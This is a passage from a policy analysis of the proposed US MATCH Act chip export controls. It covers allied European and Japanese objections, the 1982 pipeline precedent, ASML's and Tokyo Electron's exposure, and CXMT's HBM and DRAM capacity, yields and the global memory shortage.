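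Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination on an equal footing.

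Germany also has an interest in the dispute because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Zeiss warned that the measures would burden European companies disproportionately and could disrupt supply chains.

Sjoerdsma lobbied Congress in June, when NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described him as mainly irritated after meeting his American counterpart. In early December, the Dutch parliament wrote to US lawmakers, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced his own appeal to them.

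trend.at's *Niederländischer Minister will ASML-Beschränkung verhindern* (2026) reported on 7 December that Sjoerdsma would fly to Washington again two days later. The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) called the trip a last-minute effort.

Supporters can argue that Washington tried for almost four years to get agreement, and that an ally can avoid US jurisdiction by adopting the same controls itself. The Dutch would be unlikely to see that as a free choice, since the sales would stop either way.

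### The pipeline dispute of 1982

This dispute has a well-known precedent. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban threatened a pipeline that was to carry Siberian gas to western Europe. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence.

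America's allies refused to comply. Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts. A court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver seismic equipment that it had held back because of the US ban. Washington penalised several European companies, but Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982 and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline.

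The legal claim is much the same today as under Reagan, since it again rests on American technology in goods made abroad. The complaint about double standards is also similar. Reagan continued to allow sales of American grain to the Soviet Union, and in 2026 Washington has let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China case by case. The export-control package would partly address this complaint by banning sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell processors for at least 18 months.

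The Netherlands would find it much harder to defy Washington than France did in 1982. European companies already had some of the American parts they needed then, and a French company could make others. ASML needs a continuing supply of Cymer's light sources for the machines it sells everywhere, not just in China. A Dutch order to keep shipping would achieve little if the United States could block the supply of those light sources.

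The EU could try to use a 1996 law to forbid European companies to comply with US controls. It used the law in 2018, when the United States restored sanctions on Iran, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the American market.

Reagan was also able to change his mind after five months, but an act of Congress would bind the administration until the allies aligned, Congress amended the act or the five years ran out. The Dutch cabinet seems to recognise how weak its position is. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the cabinet was already preparing for the bill to pass.

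### What ASML could lose

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from nearly a third in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), drawing on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. According to 葉, JPMorgan estimates that the bill would cut ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10%.

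The two figures probably rest on different assumptions. ASML's third-quarter sales were €11.7 billion, and at that rate China's share of about a fifth would be worth about €9.4 billion a year. The $9 billion figure therefore implies that ASML would lose most of its Chinese business. JPMorgan's estimate would imply a loss of only half of that business if China still provided about a fifth of sales in 2028.

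Nicole Maes, a Dutch member of parliament, called the bill "disastrous" for ASML. Losing a tenth of its revenue would hurt the company, but it would remain very profitable. Its net profit in the third quarter was €5 billion, more than twice that of a year earlier, thanks to demand for AI chips.

ASML's argument against limiting sales is more about China than about money. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limits would only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. Members of the Dutch parliament similarly warned in their letter that Washington could undermine the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

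China is trying to replace foreign machines whatever the allies do, and CXMT's purchases were already shifting towards Chinese suppliers in 2025. A ban would speed up this shift by forcing CXMT to try out Chinese machines even where it still preferred foreign ones.

The effect of a ban would depend on the type of machine. Chinese etch and deposition tools are good enough that a ban might soon lead Tokyo Electron's Chinese customers to switch to them permanently. In lithography, Chinese companies are so far behind that a ban would probably give the allies several years before any replacement worked well. The ban on components for Chinese toolmakers could lengthen that time if the companies could not get the parts through intermediaries.

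### Japan's position and China's threats

Japan has as much at stake as the Netherlands but has not campaigned against the bill as publicly. Tokyo Electron depends on Chinese customers more than ASML does, and made more than 40% of its sales in China in 2024. The bill would also affect Nikon's immersion machines, and Canon faces similar pressure over its older kinds of lithography.

The ban on supplying and servicing the named chipmakers' plants would be a particular problem for Tokyo Electron because it would cover all the company's machines there, including models that Japan has never put on its control list.

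Japan depends on the United States for its defence, so its government has reason to avoid an open quarrel with Congress. But it also has reason to be cautious about provoking China, because Japanese manufacturers need Chinese minerals, as Toyota's warning in 2024 showed. To align with the bill, Japan would have to bar sales to named Chinese companies, which would target China much more openly than a list of machines that does not mention the country.

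Beijing has threatened countermeasures, and it has carried out such threats before. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its licensing rules, China announced controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In October 2025 it blocked exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, after the Dutch government took control of the company. European carmakers soon ran short of chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control.

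Since 2021, China has also had rules that let it forbid companies from complying with foreign laws that apply extraterritorially. If China used these rules against the MATCH Act, ASML and Tokyo Electron could face penalties in China for complying with the act and in the United States for violating it.

Retaliation has been risky for China while its chipmakers have needed Dutch and Japanese machines. China would have less reason to hold back if the machines stopped coming anyway. The threat of retaliation also gives the allies less incentive to adopt the controls voluntarily. Beijing would blame a government that adopted them itself, while one that waited for Washington to impose them would lose much the same sales but could say it had objected.

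## What the tools mean for China's supply of AI memory

Cutting CXMT off from foreign machines would affect Chinese AI mainly through memory. Chinese companies already design their own AI processors but struggle to get enough memory for them, and CXMT is the domestic supplier best placed to provide it.

### Two kinds of memory

A large language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Each time the model produces a piece of a word, a processor has to read the weights in use from memory. One reading can serve many users at once, but memory speed still often limits an AI system more than processor speed does.

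HBM suits this work because each stack has many connections to the processor. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 of them and delivers about 819 gigabytes per second, roughly 18 times as much as a standard DDR5 server module. If a model has 100 gigabytes of weights in use, eight HBM3 stacks could deliver all of them about 65 times a second, compared with fewer than four times for eight DDR5 modules.

An AI server also needs ordinary DRAM, which costs less per gigabyte than HBM. This DRAM holds data for the general-purpose processors that prepare the model's inputs and run the programs that AI agents use. It can also store parts of long conversations that do not fit in the HBM.

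In December 2024 the United States banned exports of advanced HBM to China. According to Wang and colleagues, the ban covers HBM2E, the generation before HBM3, and everything newer. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the world's HBM, so China lost legal access to nearly every supplier. Chinese buyers can still buy ordinary DRAM.

HBM still reaches China despite the ban. Wang and colleagues describe it passing through partner companies in other countries, sometimes mounted in partly assembled modules from which Chinese firms recover it. HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in September 2026 as memory became more expensive. Popa (2026) adds in *CXMT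 to start AI memory production* that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as its chip supply tightened.

### CXMT's progress with HBM

On 31 August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3. On 28 October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. The reports may differ on whether production had started because The Information counted the samples as production.

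Reuters' sources put CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix. One source said the samples performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E and would probably cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT has sent customers a revised version meant to improve the yield. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, says Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, are evaluating the memory.

CXMT also needs a facility to stack the dies. Press reports in 2024 described plans for a packaging plant in Shanghai that would cost about $2.4 billion and open in mid-2026. CXMT is also building a much larger chip plant in the city. Counterpoint Research's *CXMT’s blockbuster debut in Shanghai sets stage for next test* (2026) describes that plant as geared to AI chips, including HBM.

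HBM is still a tiny part of CXMT's business. About 99% of the company's 2025 revenue came from ordinary DRAM, and Wang and colleagues note that its prospectus does not mention HBM. They estimate that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers per month for HBM at the end of 2025. In June they expected HBM production to reach nearly 30,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026, which looks optimistic now that CXMT is planning only limited production.

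### Output, customers and plans

CXMT is much further ahead in server DRAM. *Can China's memory chip giant CXMT keep thriving after IPO* (Liu, 2026) reported in July 2026 that CXMT had begun taking orders for DDR5 server memory from Tencent and ByteDance, two of China's largest buyers of AI equipment, after they tested it. The report relies on one unnamed person and describes orders, so it does not establish that either company has signed a long-term contract. Alibaba's cloud business is already a customer, and Alibaba owns almost 4% of CXMT.

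Counterpoint Research put CXMT's capacity at 320,000 wafers per month in July 2026. Forecasts for the end of the year range from 325,000 (Morningstar, *An analysis of CXMT’s prospects ahead of its IPO*) to 350,000 (Wang and colleagues). CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue was 9% in the third quarter, down from 10% in the second but up from 5% a year earlier (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*).

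Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* reported early in 2026 that the new Shanghai plant would be two to three times the size of CXMT's Hefei base and reach volume production in 2027. CXMT is also building in Hefei and discussing a further site. In August TrendForce cited a Reuters estimate that these projects could together raise capacity above 600,000 wafers per month.

That is close to CXMT's own aim. Counterpoint Research says the company wants to double its capacity by 2030 and triple it by 2035, which would mean about 640,000 and 960,000 wafers per month. CXMT has not adopted the more ambitious target in the headline of Shilov (2026), *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*. The 30% is a forecast for China as a whole by the investor Dan Niles.

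### From scanners to AI processors

A rough calculation for a plant with a capacity of 100,000 wafers per month shows how many immersion machines these plans require and how many AI processors the resulting memory could supply.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 20 | Assumption; 15 to 30 is plausible |
| Machine speed | 275 wafers an hour | ASML's rating for its 1980i |
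| Share of rated output achieved | 65% | Assumption, allowing for maintenance and delays |
| Share of wafers used for HBM | 20% | Forecast for CXMT in 2028 by Wang and colleagues |
| HBM dies per wafer, good and bad | 500 | Assumption, for a die of about 120 square millimetres |
| Dies per stack | 8 | The shorter of the usual HBM3 designs |
| Stacks per processor | 8 | As in Huawei's Ascend 910C |

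One machine can make 275 × 24 × 30 × 0.65, or about 129,000, exposures in a 30-day month. The plant needs 2 million a month (100,000 wafers × 20 exposures each), so it requires 16 machines. It would need 12 machines at 15 exposures per wafer and 24 at 30.

The 20,000 wafers set aside for HBM carry 10 million dies, enough for 1.25 million stacks a month with no losses. The next table shows the output at different yields, meaning the share of those dies that end up in working stacks.

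| Overall yield | Stacks per month | Processors per month | Processors per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 250,000 | 31,000 | 375,000 |
| 25% | 313,000 | 39,000 | 470,000 |
| 30% | 375,000 | 47,000 | 560,000 |
| 70% | 875,000 | 109,000 | 1.3 million |

These figures are upper limits because the calculation ignores losses when the stacks are attached to the processors, and assumes that China can make enough processors and enough of the base dies that sit under each stack. Reuters' sources may also have meant the yield of individual chips, in which case fewer stacks would work.

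The HBM wafers occupy only about three of the 16 machines. Raising CXMT's yield from 25% to 70% would add as much HBM as another 36,000 wafers per month, which would require five or six more machines.

China has bought far more machines than this. ASML sold about 130 immersion machines worldwide in 2024, and 70% of them, or about 90, went to China. On the same assumptions, those machines could support about 580,000 DRAM wafers per month, although processor makers such as SMIC also need them and CXMT's share is unknown. A ban on new scanners would therefore do little to limit CXMT's HBM output in the next year or two, unless it also stopped CXMT from maintaining its existing machines.

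### Which limit binds

Yield is the main limit at present. For CXMT's eight-high HBM3, Wang and colleagues estimate yields of about 35% for the dies on the wafer and about 70% for stacking and packaging, which multiply to an overall yield of about 25%. These estimates suggest that CXMT loses more on the wafer than in stacking, although Wang and colleagues call stacking the major obstacle to its HBM. Perfect stacking and packaging would raise the overall yield to 35%, whereas doubling the yield on the wafer would raise it to nearly 50%.

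An HBM die is harder to make than an ordinary memory die because it is larger and must meet stricter performance requirements. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Better inspection tools would help CXMT find the causes of defects, but Chinese toolmakers are weak in this area. CXMT also plans to spend 35 billion yuan on wafer testing and product research, according to Yicai Global's *CXMT to Invest USD5.2 Billion to Enhance R&D, Memory Wafer Testing Capabilities* (2026). Testing can keep defective dies from being stacked with good ones.

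Stacking will matter more as stacks get taller, because each added layer is another chance for a die to crack or warp, or for a bond to fail. If each layer in an eight-high stack carries the same independent risk, a 70% stacking yield means about 95.6% of layers succeed. At that rate, stacking 12 layers would succeed only about 59% of the time, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%.

Export controls are looser on packaging than on wafer processing, and CXMT has experienced Chinese packaging partners such as Tongfu Microelectronics. The MATCH Act would narrow that gap by banning etch and deposition tools used to make the vertical wires in HBM.

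Etching capacitors does not seem to be holding CXMT back yet. In September 2026 CXMT announced mass production on its fifth-generation process, G5, with capacitors 45 times as tall as they are wide (Zhang and Tao, 2026, *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production*). China's AMEC says its machines can reach twice that ratio. Reaching it does not prove the machines can make DRAM capacitors, because a plant also has to etch billions of very narrow holes to the same depth and width.

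The lack of EUV will matter most in later generations. CXMT gives the finest half-pitch of G5 as 11.95 nanometres and says it reaches this by quadruple patterning, or two rounds of doubling, so the scanner only has to print a half-pitch of about 48 nanometres. The scanner's limit is 39 nanometres, at which quadruple patterning would give a half-pitch of just under 10 nanometres.

This leaves room for roughly one more step of shrinking, although alignment errors and defects may use up some of it. Morningstar also expects conventional progress to become increasingly difficult for CXMT beyond the next generation. But HBM3E does not require EUV, since Micron makes its version without it.

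### Fast growth or a ceiling

Analysts mostly agree that CXMT will add a lot of wafer capacity, but disagree about how much that will be worth. The most bullish forecasts come from banks and investment researchers. Nomura expects CXMT's shipments to grow by 40% to 45% a year until 2030 and its market share to reach 18% by the end of 2028, according to fnnews (2026). TweakTown reports that Citrini Research thinks Chinese DRAM makers together could reach 1.41 million wafers per month by 2030, helped by state finance and plants that take only about 12 months to build.

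Counterpoint Research forecasts that CXMT will make only 11% of the world's DRAM bits by 2028. Wang and colleagues expect 12% in 2027, even though CXMT should by then have about 17% of the world's wafer capacity. Their figures imply that a CXMT wafer carries only about 70% as many bits as the average wafer, because its cells are larger and more of its chips fail. The limits on CXMT's tools reduce the bits it gets from each wafer well before they stop it from building plants.

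Nomura's forecast that CXMT's market share will reach 18% by the end of 2028 looks too high. Even if CXMT's shipments grow as fast as Nomura expects, its share will reach 18% only if the whole market grows by only about 12% a year. But Wang and colleagues expect Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to increase their combined wafer capacity by about 12% in 2027 and about 17% in 2028, not counting the extra bits that newer processes put on each wafer.

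Even the more cautious forecasts assume that CXMT can keep buying chipmaking equipment. Wang and colleagues expect it to add 150,000 wafers per month in 2027 and 2028, which would take about 23 immersion scanners on the assumptions above. If the MATCH Act became law and CXMT did not already have spare scanners, much of that growth would be in doubt.

Chinese engineers may find ways around the ceiling. Counterpoint Research points to upright transistors, which take up less area, and to bonding whole wafers together. Its analyst Neil Shah thinks the controls could push CXMT to adopt such designs before its rivals, which have expensive existing equipment to protect. But the rivals are developing similar designs, and CXMT would need good etch, deposition and bonding tools to make them in volume. Morningstar thinks workarounds may keep the gap from widening but will not close it, and that view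 is more convincing for the next few years.

### Would curbs make the shortage worse?

Memory was scarce throughout 2026. World DRAM revenue in the third quarter was about $200 billion, more than four times that of a year earlier, according to 박, but shipments measured in bits grew by only about 4%. Wang and colleagues expect supply to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by a low- to mid-teens percentage in 2027.

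CXMT's output eases this shortage even though the company made 97% of its 2025 sales in greater China. DRAM is largely interchangeable, so a Chinese company that could not buy from CXMT would bid against other buyers for Korean chips.

The effect of a ban would depend on whether it stopped CXMT's existing plants or only their expansion. If CXMT kept its existing plants running but could not add capacity after 2026, it would have capacity for about 350,000 wafers per month at the end of 2027, instead of the 420,000 that Wang and colleagues expect. The world would lose about 2% of its DRAM bits. If all CXMT's plants stopped, the world would lose about 12%, and the shortage would nearly double. A ban on servicing would probably cut supply by about 2% at first, and by more as machines broke down.

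Apple has shown how much large buyers want another supplier. Liu cites reports by the Financial Times and Bloomberg that Apple was lobbying Washington for clearance to buy from CXMT. In September a CXMT representative would not discuss Apple but said CXMT was open to customers worldwide, according to iTiger's *CXMT Highlights Smartphone, AI Advances as Market Share Climbs*.

The Pentagon's list does not bar Apple from buying CXMT's chips, but the company has reason to seek political approval first. In 2022 it shelved a plan to use YMTC's flash memory after members of Congress objected. From December 2027, US law will also restrict federal purchases of electronics containing CXMT's chips.

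Supporters of tighter controls can reply that CXMT will keep its new skills and plants after the shortage ends. Morningstar expects CXMT's rivals to add a lot of capacity from late 2027 and prices to fall from 2029. Profits from ordinary DRAM also fund CXMT's work on HBM, the memory used for AI, an approach that an analyst quoted by CCPIT recommends. Any machine that CXMT buys for phone memory can also make dies for HBM, so it is hard for the United States to help Apple without also helping Huawei.

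This is a good argument against selling CXMT more machines, but a weaker one for ending servicing at all its plants. The MATCH Act's deadline would fall in 2027, when Wang and colleagues expect the shortage to be at its worst, and most of the lost output would be ordinary memory. HBM output might fall least. CXMT currently has commercial reasons to favour ordinary DRAM, which earns more and yields over three times as many bits per wafer. But if it had fewer wafers, Beijing could press it to protect the small share that goes to AI processors and cut supply to phone and computer makers instead.

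Controls aimed only at HBM would harm the rest of the world much less than broader controls. They could restrict new sales of tools for making HBM's vertical wires and for inspecting wafers, which affect the steps where CXMT loses most of its HBM. CXMT would keep most of its existing output of ordinary DRAM.
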